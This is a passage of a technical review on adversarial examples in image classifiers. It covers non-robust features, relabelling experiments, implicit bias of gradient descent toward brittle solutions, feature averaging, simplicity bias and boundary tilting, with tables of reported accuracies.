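In the example with 10,000 weak features, an attack of size 0.06 reduces the sturdy feature's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.84, but reduces that of the scaled average of the weak features from 0.95 to −0.95. Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so it does not favor the sturdy feature.

### Training on wrong labels

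To find out whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only such features should predict the label:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
3. They altered the picture by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 to make the network answer with the target class. Spread evenly, this changes each pixel value by about 2/255.
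4. They labelled the altered picture with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. For example, when the target is always the next class, every picture of a cat is labelled "deer". The team repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird".

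| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was lower when pictures were relabelled as the next class, but that result is more convincing, because a network that learned from visible shapes would call cats deer and get almost every test picture wrong. The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test pictures and the next class for only 16.2%. When an adversarially trained network was used to make the alterations, the new network was right on only 5.8% and gave the next class for 65.5%. In the main experiment, the new network therefore learned from patterns that the ordinary network used and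 the adversarially trained one did not.

### Training on "robustified" pictures

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training picture, they took a second picture at random and altered it until it produced the same response as the first in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the altered picture the first picture's label. The altered picture should contain the patterns that the adversarially trained network uses, while any other patterns come from an unrelated picture. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network.

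| Training | Unaltered pictures | L2 attacks of size 0.25 | L2 attacks of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified pictures produced a partly robust network, so the choice of data matters. But the robustness is limited. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, accuracy was 18.9% under perturbations of L2 size 0.5 and 12.4% under perturbations of L∞ size 4/255.

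In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained on robustified pictures had only 2.0% accuracy against perturbations of L∞ size 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They then used this network to build another set of pictures in the same way, and these resembled the control pictures more than the robustified ones. They conclude that ordinary training had found fragile patterns again, even in pictures built from a robust network's features. Robustifying the data does not prevent this, because which patterns a network uses also depends on how it processes pictures.

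### A mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues return to Gaussian clouds to explain this mathematically. Two equally common classes have means μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Because of the factor Σ⁻¹, it measures a step relative to the spread of the data in that direction, as the Mahalanobis distance does. The attacker, however, is limited by ordinary L2 distance. In a direction where the data vary little, a step that is short in L2 distance can be long by the classifier's measure. Non-robust features correspond to this mismatch between the two distances.

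The team proves that, for a fixed total variance, an attack does the least damage when the clouds are round and the two distances agree up to scale. Their measure of damage is how much less probable the attacked inputs become under the model, not the error rate. For a slightly simplified attack, they also prove that adversarial training replaces Σ with

Σ<sub>r</sub> = ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the permitted attack grows. The classifier then behaves as if every direction had a variance of at least 1/λ.

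Suppose the means are ±(1, 0.05) and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.01. The most accurate rule gives the second coordinate 500 times the weight of the first. It misclassifies fewer than one input in a million, but its average margin is only 0.05. With 1/λ = 0.01, adversarial training treats the two variances as about 1.02 and 0.011 instead of 1 and 0.0001. The average margin rises to 0.26 and the error rate to 11%.

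Both classes are equally narrow in this example, and the boundary lies halfway between them. The optimal rule is brittle because the classes are only 0.1 apart in the one direction that separates them reliably. Richardson and Weiss studied a different cause of brittleness, a narrow class beside a wide one.

### Attacks that teach nothing

The online journal Distill published a discussion of these experiments in 2019. One contribution, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), described an attack that fools a network without producing useful training data. An ordinary attack changes a picture to lower one network's loss for the wrong label. Nakkiran's attack also lowers the loss for the correct label on ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, so its changes fool the first network but not the others.

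The table compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ size of 8/255. The last column shows accuracy on normal test pictures after training on altered pictures labelled with the next class.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on relabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

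The 2.5% figure is below chance because the new network learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels. It assigned 75.9% of the test pictures to the next class.

This result has a possible flaw. The attack lowers the other networks' loss for the correct label, so it may add patterns of the original class, which would strengthen the link between that class and the wrong label. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random targets, where patterns of the original class do not predict the new label. Accuracy was 11.3%, close to chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary attacks. Nakkiran's alterations therefore seem to contain almost no information about the target class that a new network can use.

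The figures for the ordinary attack also complicate the original finding by Ilyas and colleagues, whose network relied more on fragile patterns than on visible shapes. In Nakkiran's version, the new network gave the next class for 40.4% of test pictures and the correct class for only 23.7%, so it relied more on visible shapes. With L2 attacks of size 2.5, the figures were 27.3% and 33.2%, which agrees with the original finding. Which patterns a network relies on more therefore depends on the details of the attack and the training.

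Nakkiran also constructed data with no fragile patterns. The pictures are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and a simple linear rule can tell the black pictures from the white ones under any L∞ attack of size up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a convolutional network on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. An L∞ attack of size 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture.

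This is a clear case of faulty learning. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data. It became brittle as it fitted the wrong labels, because it then had to give different answers to pictures that differ only in their noise. Nakkiran's example shows that memorising wrong labels can make a trained network brittle, even though Suggala and colleagues' squares had shown that such labels need not make the best classifier brittle.

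### The original team's answer

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept both of Nakkiran's results. Their claim is that fixing adversarial examples that are "bugs" would not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit patterns that help to classify normal pictures. They had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that they come purely from the dataset. They add that the black and white squares cause no brittleness without wrong labels or overfitting.

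They also see Nakkiran's attack as support for their explanation of why one network's adversarial examples often fool another. In their own experiments, they trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. Nakkiran's alterations fit this trend, since they don't fool new networks and new networks learn nothing from them.

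Another contributor, Gabriel Goh, pointed out that in the version with random targets, a network might still learn from visible features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack that shifts it by 0.1 towards the new label cannot reverse it, but creates a slight correlation with that label, which a network can learn. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but say the version with the next class rules this out, because in that version a robust feature still points to the wrong class after the attack.

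*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raised the possibility that the second network merely copies the first. The original team replied that the second network cannot be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. If it copies the first network's patterns, those patterns must also occur in normal photographs, or the second network would fail on the test photographs. This reply is convincing on the narrow point that useful patterns exist.

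### How much depends on the network and its training

Crawford and colleagues measured how often standard attacks on CIFAR-10 exploit a weakness of a single network. They trained four more networks in the same way and checked how much an alteration changed their combined answer. They compared this change with the usual difference between the answers for normal pictures of the two classes. If the change was less than a tenth of that difference, the alteration probably exploited a weakness of the attacked network alone.

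At an L∞ size of 1/255, 64% of successful attacks fell below this threshold. The share dropped to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. At 8/255, the most common attack size, nearly all successful attacks therefore exploited something that all five networks shared. Ordinary adversarial examples were also more stable than those made with Nakkiran's method. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the network still gave the target class for 95% of ordinary examples, but returned to the correct class for 86% of those made with Nakkiran's method.

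All five networks had the same design and training, so a weakness they share may not come from the data alone. On Richardson and Weiss's symmetric faces, convolutional networks were brittle even though the optimal classifier was robust, so the same training method can lead many networks to the same mistake.

Li and colleagues tested whether fragile patterns remain useful under other kinds of training. They used three methods that learn from pictures without labels: contrastive learning, which matches different versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts; and diffusion, which removes added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's internal responses and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with normal pictures.

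On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods, including ordinary training, was 0.79 for robustified pictures but 0.31 for pictures containing the fragile patterns of an ordinary network. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.67 and 0.13, although ordinary training still reached 0.65 with the fragile patterns. Li and colleagues conclude that these patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not "real" features.

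That conclusion holds only if a real feature must be useful under every kind of training. A pattern that helps to label new photographs is predictive even if a network trained without labels does not use it. The experiment does show that the fragile patterns a network uses depend on the training method as well as the data. When the team extracted fragile patterns from a contrastive network, contrastive training on them reached 60% accuracy and ordinary training only 19%.

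### Patterns that networks use but may not need

The relabelling experiment shows that photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label and that ordinary networks use them, but not that an accurate classifier has to use them. A new example worked out here, which slightly changes the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, shows the difference between using these patterns and needing them.

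Suppose the sturdy feature always equals the label, and the 10,000 weak features stay the same. A rule that uses only the sturdy feature is then perfectly accurate and robust. But a learner that weights each feature by its average product with the label gives the sturdy feature a weight of 1 and each weak one a weight of 0.03. On a typical input, the sturdy feature adds 1 to the score of the correct class, and the weak ones together add 9. The learner is right on 99.96% of inputs, but an attack of size 0.06 changes the 9 to −9 and flips nearly every answer.

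We then attack every input in this way, give it the opposite label and train a second learner of the same kind. The sturdy feature conflicts with every new label, but the weak features outweigh it, and the second learner correctly classifies 99.6% of unaltered inputs. The relabelling experiment therefore succeeds even on data where brittleness is purely a learning failure.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that training may produce a brittle classifier even when a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. They describe a two-dimensional example in which training with any standard loss does this, and only adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the fragile coordinate. The brittle classifier in their example is still accurate. Tsipras and colleagues likewise write that networks might rely on brittle features even when a perfect robust classifier exists.

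Networks lose accuracy in adversarial training, perhaps because they need the fragile patterns. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, measured this loss on five collections of medical images. Accuracy fell by 2 to 12 percentage points, for example from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue samples. Networks trained on relabelled images with random targets did much better than chance, reaching 59% on the tissue samples, where guessing would give 11%.

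When the team changed the contrast of the test images, blurred them or degraded them in other ways, the adversarially trained network overtook the ordinary one in four of the five collections. On the tissue samples, it reached 45.8%, compared with 24.9% for the ordinary network. Patterns that help on images from the same source can thus hurt performance when image quality changes.

Fragile patterns may also mislead networks on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 4.3%. Removing fine detail from the photographs in that 4.3% corrected the ordinary network's answer on up to 32% of them. But any two networks disagree on some photographs, and almost any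 change to photographs that a network gets wrong will correct some of its answers. Cropping 2% from the edges moved about a third of the photographs out of this smaller group and a similar number of others into it. Many photographs in the group may simply lie near a decision boundary.

The adversarially trained network was 5.7 points less accurate overall on these photographs. Neither this gap nor the one on medical images shows how much accuracy the best robust classifier would lose. Mouton and colleagues used TRADES, which also lowered accuracy on the synthetic faces, where robustness did not require any loss.

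## Well-separated clusters: how gradient descent passes over a robust solution

Training on the synthetic faces produced brittle networks, although a robust classifier with the same accuracy existed. The experiment does not explain why training missed it. For simpler data and smaller networks, several teams have proved which solution gradient descent finds and how close its decision boundary is to the data. Most of these proofs use compact clusters that lie far apart, so the data cannot be the cause of the brittleness.

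### Small weights and wide margins

A network that classifies MNIST digits with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has about 786,000 weights, but MNIST has only 60,000 training pictures. Countless settings of the weights therefore label every training picture correctly. Gradient descent reaches some of these settings and not others, although the loss has no term that favors them. This tendency is called implicit bias, and most researchers who study it are trying to explain why networks do well on new data.

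The theory is most complete for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant (the offset), then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's score is a weighted sum of these outputs, and the sign of the score gives the class. Doubling every weight and offset multiplies the score by four but doesn't change the class, so the class depends only on the proportions between the weights and offsets.

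Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved where these proportions end up under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough that the network gets every training example right, the weights grow without limit, but their proportions converge. The limit is a stationary point of this problem:

minimise the sum of squares of all weights and offsets, subject to y<sub>i</sub> · score(x<sub>i</sub>) ≥ 1 for every training example i

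Here the label y<sub>i</sub> is 1 or −1. At a stationary point, no small change gives a first-order improvement, but a better solution may exist elsewhere.

For a linear classifier with score w · x, solving this problem gives the widest possible margin, because the distance from x to the boundary is |w · x|/‖w‖ and the solution is the smallest w that keeps all scores at 1 or more. In a network with a hidden layer, the smallest weights may not give the widest margin, so implicit bias may not make the network robust. The sum of squares depends on how large the weights must be to produce the scores at the training examples, but the margin depends on how fast the score changes when the input moves, and a move can activate units that were inactive before.

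### One hundred clusters at right angles

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study k clusters whose centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. Suppose half the clusters belong to each class. Any two centres are √2 apart, so if we ignore the slight noise around them, no classifier can give every centre a margin above √2/2, or about 0.71. A classifier that gives each input the class of its nearest centre reaches this limit.

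Another rule adds up all the cluster directions:

score(x) = Σ<sub>class 1</sub> μ<sub>j</sub> · x − Σ<sub>class −1</sub> μ<sub>j</sub> · x

At the centre of a cluster in class 1, one term equals 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1 and the answer is right. An attacker can move the input by 1/k away from every centre of class 1 and by 1/k towards every centre of class −1. Each of these k steps lowers the score by 1/k, so together they bring it to 0. Because the steps are at right angles, their combined length is √k × 1/k = 1/√k. With 100 clusters, 100 steps of 0.01 move the input by a total of 0.1, compared with the 0.71 needed against the nearest-centre rule.

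The attack direction is the sum of the centres of class −1 minus the sum of the centres of class 1. It doesn't depend on the input, so one perturbation moves every member of class 1 to the boundary, and its reverse does the same for class −1.

A new calculation shows why a preference for small weights leads towards the brittle rule. The table compares three ReLU networks that score each of the 100 centres exactly 1 or −1. In each network, the weights are divided between the layers to minimise the sum of their squares.

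| Network | Sum of squares | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, each adding up the centres of one class | 28 | 0.10 |
| One unit per cluster, no offset | 200 | 0.14 |
| One unit per cluster, silent until the input is halfway to its centre | 447 | at least 0.50 |

The last two networks follow an example in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022). Without an offset, the 50 units of the opposite class are all exactly at their switching point, so a tiny step in 50 directions at once turns them all on. An offset keeps them off until the input moves far, but it requires larger weights.

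### Proofs for trained networks

Vardi and colleagues proved that trained networks are brittle on data of this kind. Their data are m training points of length √d in d dimensions, nearly at right angles to each other, with a substantial fraction in each class. They construct a robust network, with one unit per point, that no change smaller than a fixed fraction of √d can fool. They also show that at every stationary point of the small-weights problem, a change of order √(d/m) can fool the network on every training point. Relative to input length, this change is of order 1/√m, as in the cluster example.

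The proof moves a training point of class 1 in the direction opposite to the sum of all training points, each multiplied by its label. The point starts with a score of exactly 1, because at these stationary points every training point meets the constraint exactly. The move never increases the contribution of the units that favour class 1. The first part of the move brings every opposing unit at least to the point where it switches on, and the rest raises the opposing units' combined output by at least 2, so the score falls to −1 or below.

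The result holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights, as long as training drives the loss to zero. The same perturbation also works against every network that gradient flow could reach from these data. This is one possible reason adversarial examples for one network often fool another, as Szegedy and colleagues had observed.

The theorem covers at most about d/3 training points if they are exactly at right angles, and only about √d/log d if their directions are random. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues found the same effect with as many as d<sup>1.5</sup> points. A single small perturbation flipped the classification of every point with a score close to the minimum, and these points made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But the labels in these experiments were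 random, so the networks could only memorise them.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the proof to new inputs. It replaces the single points with k round Gaussian clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles. The training set must contain at least k ln²(d) examples, roughly enough to include every cluster, and may be far larger than d. Gradient flow then leads to a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly, however many surplus units it has. Yet a single perturbation of order √(d/k) flips the network's answer on almost all of them. For the same data, the paper constructs another network that only changes larger than √d/8 can fool.

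They also compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. If the clusters are tight, both are accurate, but an attacker needs a change of order √d to fool the nearest-neighbour rule. The training set therefore contains enough information for a robust classifier, and a very simple method can use it. The RBF SVM's advantage over networks on the synthetic faces is consistent with this.

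The conditions of the theorem are strict. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, they allow at most nine clusters, even if the centres are at right angles and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. With a standard deviation of 1, they allow none. "Of order √(d/k)" also leaves out a constant factor, so the theorem gives no usable number for so few clusters. These are limits of the proof, and the effect may well occur outside them.

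### Averaged features and finer labels

The proofs by Vardi, Frei and their colleagues apply in the limit of infinite training time and do not describe what the hidden units have learned. Min and Vidal conjectured that a ReLU network trained from very small initial weights becomes the two-unit network in the table, with one unit for the average of each class.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for ordinary gradient descent with finite steps, using a slightly simpler network in which training changes only the first layer. After a limited number of steps, the weights of every hidden unit are close to a multiple of the sum of its class's cluster centres. The network is almost perfectly accurate on new inputs, but its accuracy is close to zero under attacks of order √(d/k).

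The proof requires the dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which for ten clusters is about ten billion if the hidden constant is near 1. In their experiment, Li and colleagues used ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training examples, and the units still learned averages. The effect therefore seems to occur in far fewer dimensions than the proof requires.

They then changed only the labels, marking each training example with its cluster instead of its class, and trained a network with k outputs to predict the cluster. Adding up the probabilities of the clusters in each class turned this network into a two-class classifier. They prove that gradient descent now aligns each unit with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting classifier withstands attacks of order √d, the best possible up to a constant factor.

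The finer labels do not guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues construct a network that names almost every cluster correctly but is still brittle, because each of its units adds the centres of the whole class to its own. Gradient descent avoids this solution, and its implicit bias leads to a robust network when it trains on the finer labels. On the same inputs with two-class labels, that bias leads to a brittle network. The clusters are so far apart that a learner could find them without cluster labels, so the brittleness under two-class labels is a learning failure.

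### An activation function that changes the outcome

Min and Vidal kept the two-class labels and changed the hidden units. When w · x is positive, an ordinary ReLU unit outputs w · x, while theirs outputs (w · x)<sup>p</sup>/‖w‖<sup>p−1</sup>. Both output 0 when w · x is negative, and they are identical when p = 1. For inputs of length 1, their unit's output is the ReLU output multiplied by cos<sup>p−1</sup> θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. At higher p, a unit therefore responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

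This makes averaging expensive. With 50 clusters per class, the average direction has a cosine of only 1/√50, or 0.14, with each centre. The earlier calculation, repeated for these units, gives the following sums of squares for 100 clusters:

| Power p | Two averaging units | One unit per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,414 | 200 |

When p is 3 or more, small weights and a wide margin go together. This agrees with Min and Vidal's own analysis, which follows the units through early training. If all weights start out tiny, the units first turn towards particular directions and only later grow. The centres of a unit's own class attract it, each with a strength proportional to the cosine of the angle between unit and centre, raised to the power p − 1. If a unit's cosine is 0.6 with one centre and 0.3 with another, then with p = 1 both attract it equally and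 it turns towards a direction between them. With p = 3 the nearer centre attracts it four times as strongly, and this advantage grows as the unit turns.

They proved that for p of 2 or more, a network with one unit per cluster withstands nearly all attacks smaller than 0.71, if the noise is low enough for the number of clusters. At first they only conjectured that training finds this network, and they tested the conjecture with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. With p = 1, the influential units learned only the two class averages. With p = 3, they learned all ten centres, and the network was much more robust.

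A year later, Min and Vidal (2025) proved a result for round Gaussian clusters with centres at right angles to each other in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. Gradient flow with the new activation finds a classifier that withstands the largest L2 attacks any accurate classifier can withstand, without training on adversarial examples. Whether gradient descent misses the robust solution on such data therefore depends on the form of the hidden units.

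### How long training takes to widen a margin

Even where implicit bias leads to the widest margin, training may take a very long time to reach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied this in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, using about the smallest example possible. The network has two ReLU units and takes a single number as input, and the training set has two points, −1 in one class and 1 in the other. The best boundary is at 0, which gives both points a margin of 1.

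Once the network classifies both points correctly and each unit responds only to its own point, the boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

where w and b are the weights and offsets of the two units. The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never exactly zero. The denominator grows without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps t, because the loss gets flatter as the scores rise. The boundary therefore approaches 0 at a rate of 1/ln(t). Roughly speaking, halving the remaining distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

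With a standard initialization, the offsets are zero and the boundary starts at exactly 0. Training first pushes it away from this ideal position and then brings it back very slowly. Gilmer and colleagues had seen a similar drift when they trained a network on concentric spheres from a perfect start.

Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations, of which 2,368 reached a low loss. In about a tenth of these, the numerator settled at 1 or more. In such a run, the boundary comes within 0.01 of the ideal position only when the denominator reaches 100. Under their update rules, that would take on the order of 10⁴⁴ steps.

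But the margin falls only slightly short of the optimum. With a numerator of 1 and their step size of 0.05, the same rules put the boundary only about 0.08 from the ideal position after a million steps, which makes the margin 92% of the optimum. The networks trained on the synthetic faces reached about a quarter of the optimum, and averaging 100 clusters gives a seventh. The kind of slow convergence proved here can't explain gaps that large. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, but their proof covers only this network.

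### Networks that use too little of the input

The averaging network is brittle because it responds to every cluster direction at once, whereas networks in other examples are brittle because they use little of what separates the classes.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, compare networks with the best possible classifier on d random points in d dimensions, each its own class. That classifier picks the class of the nearest point, and with 3,072 dimensions it withstands changes of up to about 39. The researchers prove that a change whose size does not grow with d can fool a linear network that gives each point a score of exactly 1 for its own class and exactly 0 for every other. The required change is typically about 2.

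A score that must be 0 at all the other points can depend only on the part of a point that is at right angles to all of them. The other 3,071 points leave just one such direction. A typical point has a length of 55, but its component in that direction has a length of only about 1, and the attacker has to change only that component. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. They suggest that the fragile patterns other researchers have found in photographs may be compressed parts of robust features.

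The theorem's result depends mostly on requiring exact zeros. A linear network that uses the training points as its weights gives each point a score of about 3,072 for its own class and at most a few hundred for any other. It labels every point correctly and is almost as robust as the nearest-point rule. The usual training loss does not require exact zeros, and the theorem assumes them rather than deriving them from training. Gao and colleagues justify the assumption with experiments, and report that networks trained in practice, including some for ImageNet, match their predictions well. This supports compression as one cause of brittleness, but hardly as "the root cause".

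Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, observed that trained networks left useful information unused. Each input in their main dataset has 50 coordinates, any one of which predicts the label perfectly. In the first coordinate, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. In each of the others, the classes alternate across five separate intervals, or slabs, so a classifier needs four thresholds. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces its decision boundary needs, so the first coordinate is the simplest. They also rotate the data at random so that no coordinate is singled out in the network's input.

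To find out which coordinates a network used, the researchers shuffled some of them between test inputs. Shuffling the first coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others had almost no effect, so the network had learned only the first coordinate, the simplest feature.

Relying on one coordinate makes the margin narrow, with the closest inputs only 0.1 from the threshold. But members of opposite classes differ by at least 0.2 in every coordinate, so they are at least 0.2 × √50 = 1.41 apart, and a classifier that used all 50 coordinates could give every input a margin of at least 0.71. Typical inputs come closer to that margin, at about 0.55 from the threshold.

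The preference for simple features can also lower accuracy. In another dataset, the first coordinate was noisy, so a threshold on it could be right at most 95% of the time, while the slabs still predicted the label perfectly. Networks again relied on the first coordinate alone. Adversarial training made networks somewhat more robust on the slab data but did not produce the classifier with the widest margin.

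Training settles on a flat or nearly flat boundary both when the network uses too many directions and when it uses too few. A flat boundary is enough to separate the classes in the cluster data and in the slab data with a clean first coordinate. The robust boundary has many bends because it has to pass midway between groups that lie in many different places. The linear SVM's small margins on the synthetic faces probably have the same cause.

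### From clusters to real images

The theorems about trained networks apply to fully connected networks with a single hidden layer, and those that describe what the units learn also require very small starting weights. Other solutions may be easy for convolutional networks to learn, and photographs do not form round clusters at right angles to one another. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same mechanisms operate in convolutional networks trained on photographs.

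Shah and colleagues joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, so that one class showed a zero above a car and the other a one above a truck. Standard convolutional networks classified these pictures almost perfectly but used only the digit. When the researchers swapped the digits at random between pictures, the networks did little better than guessing, although the vehicle still identified the class. This confirms the preference for simple features in real architectures, though the pictures were designed to offer an unusually easy shortcut.

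Li and colleagues tested how finer labels affect ResNet18, a common convolutional network. They divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and the MNIST digits into odd and even. Networks trained on all ten labels were more robust in the two-way decision than networks trained only on the two groups. In a separate test, they retrained only the last layers of a ResNet18. The weights showed averages of the original classes after training with two labels, and separate classes after training with ten.

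However, finer labels are far from a complete remedy. Networks for CIFAR-10 normally learn all ten labels and are still very brittle. Each class may contain many further groups that the labels do not separate, such as cars seen from different sides, but the experiments do not test this. For photographs, the finer labels may also add information that a learner could not infer from the pictures and the two-way labels.

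Min and Vidal tested their activation function on telling odd digits from even ones, using a network with one hidden layer and ordinary starting weights. They first subtracted the average picture from every digit. Pictures of the same digit then tended to point in similar directions, while pictures of different digits were nearly at right angles or pointed away from each other. Higher powers p made the network more robust to L∞ attacks and slightly more accurate. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the explanation that holds for ideal clusters does not fully apply. The new activation also helped when the network had to name the digit, a task where the labels already separate the groups.

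For photographs of objects, they used a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet to extract features from pictures in Caltech256, which has 256 classes. These features form much clearer clusters than pixels do. A shallow network with the new activation then sorted them into ten arbitrary groups of classes, and a higher p again improved both accuracy and robustness. Only this shallow network was new, and the convolutional layers before it were unchanged. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, also look for clusters in the internal features of trained networks, aiming to guarantee robustness.

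The number of clusters limits how much averaging can explain. With ten clusters, the averaging rule has a margin of 0.32, which is less than half the optimum of 0.71, but a change of that size would still be noticeable. Reducing the margin to a quarter of the optimum, as on the synthetic faces, would take about 32 clusters at right angles to each other. The face models contain many separate sheets, but nobody has checked whether the networks trained on them average the sheets in this way.

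## Flat data and single dots: unused directions and the effect of convolution

Feature averaging makes a network sensitive to directions that separate the classes. A network can also be sensitive to directions in which the training pictures do not vary. Classifying the pictures does not require this sensitivity, so the brittleness it causes must come from the network or its training.

### A boundary that leans over the data

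Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, explain how two classes can be far apart while every picture lies close to the decision boundary. In a two-dimensional illustration, the data lie on a horizontal line, with one class a unit to the left of the centre and the other a unit to the right. The rest of the plane represents images that never occur. A vertical boundary through the centre gives both classes a margin of 1. Tilting the boundary around the centre until it makes an angle of 6° with the line leaves every classification unchanged but shrinks the margin to sin 6°, or about 0.10. An attacker can then cross the boundary by moving a picture almost straight up or down, away from all pictures of either class.

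This can happen even when the data are not perfectly flat. Suppose the inputs have a variance of 1 along the line and one millionth at right angles to it. Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° away from upright changes the answer for only 0.2% of inputs. The same tilt cuts a typical input's margin to about a sixth of its size.

Some tilt can be useful, because a direction in which the data vary little may still help to separate the classes. Tanay and Griffin therefore use the most accurate linear classifier as their reference. Tilt up to that point improves accuracy, but any further tilt is avoidable, because another classifier is at least as accurate and less brittle. In their experiments, linear SVMs with weak regularisation tilted too far because they used low-variance directions to fit individual training images.

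*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes tilt along low-variance directions. Ilyas and colleagues' formula for Gaussian clouds supports this, because in that setting adversarial training has the same effect as raising the variance in every direction to at least a minimum level.

The sketch shows that a boundary can tilt without losing accuracy, but not why training would tilt it. A linear SVM trained on perfectly flat data would keep the boundary upright, because that gives the widest margin. Tanay and Griffin trained one on pictures whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black or entirely white. The right half had 5,000 pixels but varied in only one direction. The SVM ignored the noise and gave the pixels on the right nearly equal weights, so an attacker had to turn the whole right half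 grey to fool it.

### Starting weights that training never changes

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) traces the tilt to the network's random initial weights. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and training changes only the weights into this layer. The inputs have d dimensions, but all the data lie in a flat subspace, so they do not vary along the ℓ directions perpendicular to it.

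Gradient descent changes a unit's weights by adding multiples of training inputs. These inputs all lie in the subspace, so every update does too. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training. It doesn't affect the loss, because its dot product with every training input is zero. But once an attacker moves an input off the subspace, this part of the weights changes the score.

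Suppose k of the m units are active at an input in the subspace. A tiny step in the most sensitive unused direction then changes the score by g times the length of the step. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with standard starting weights and with a probability that approaches 1 as ℓ grows,

√(kℓ/(2md)) ≤ g ≤ √(2kℓ/(md))

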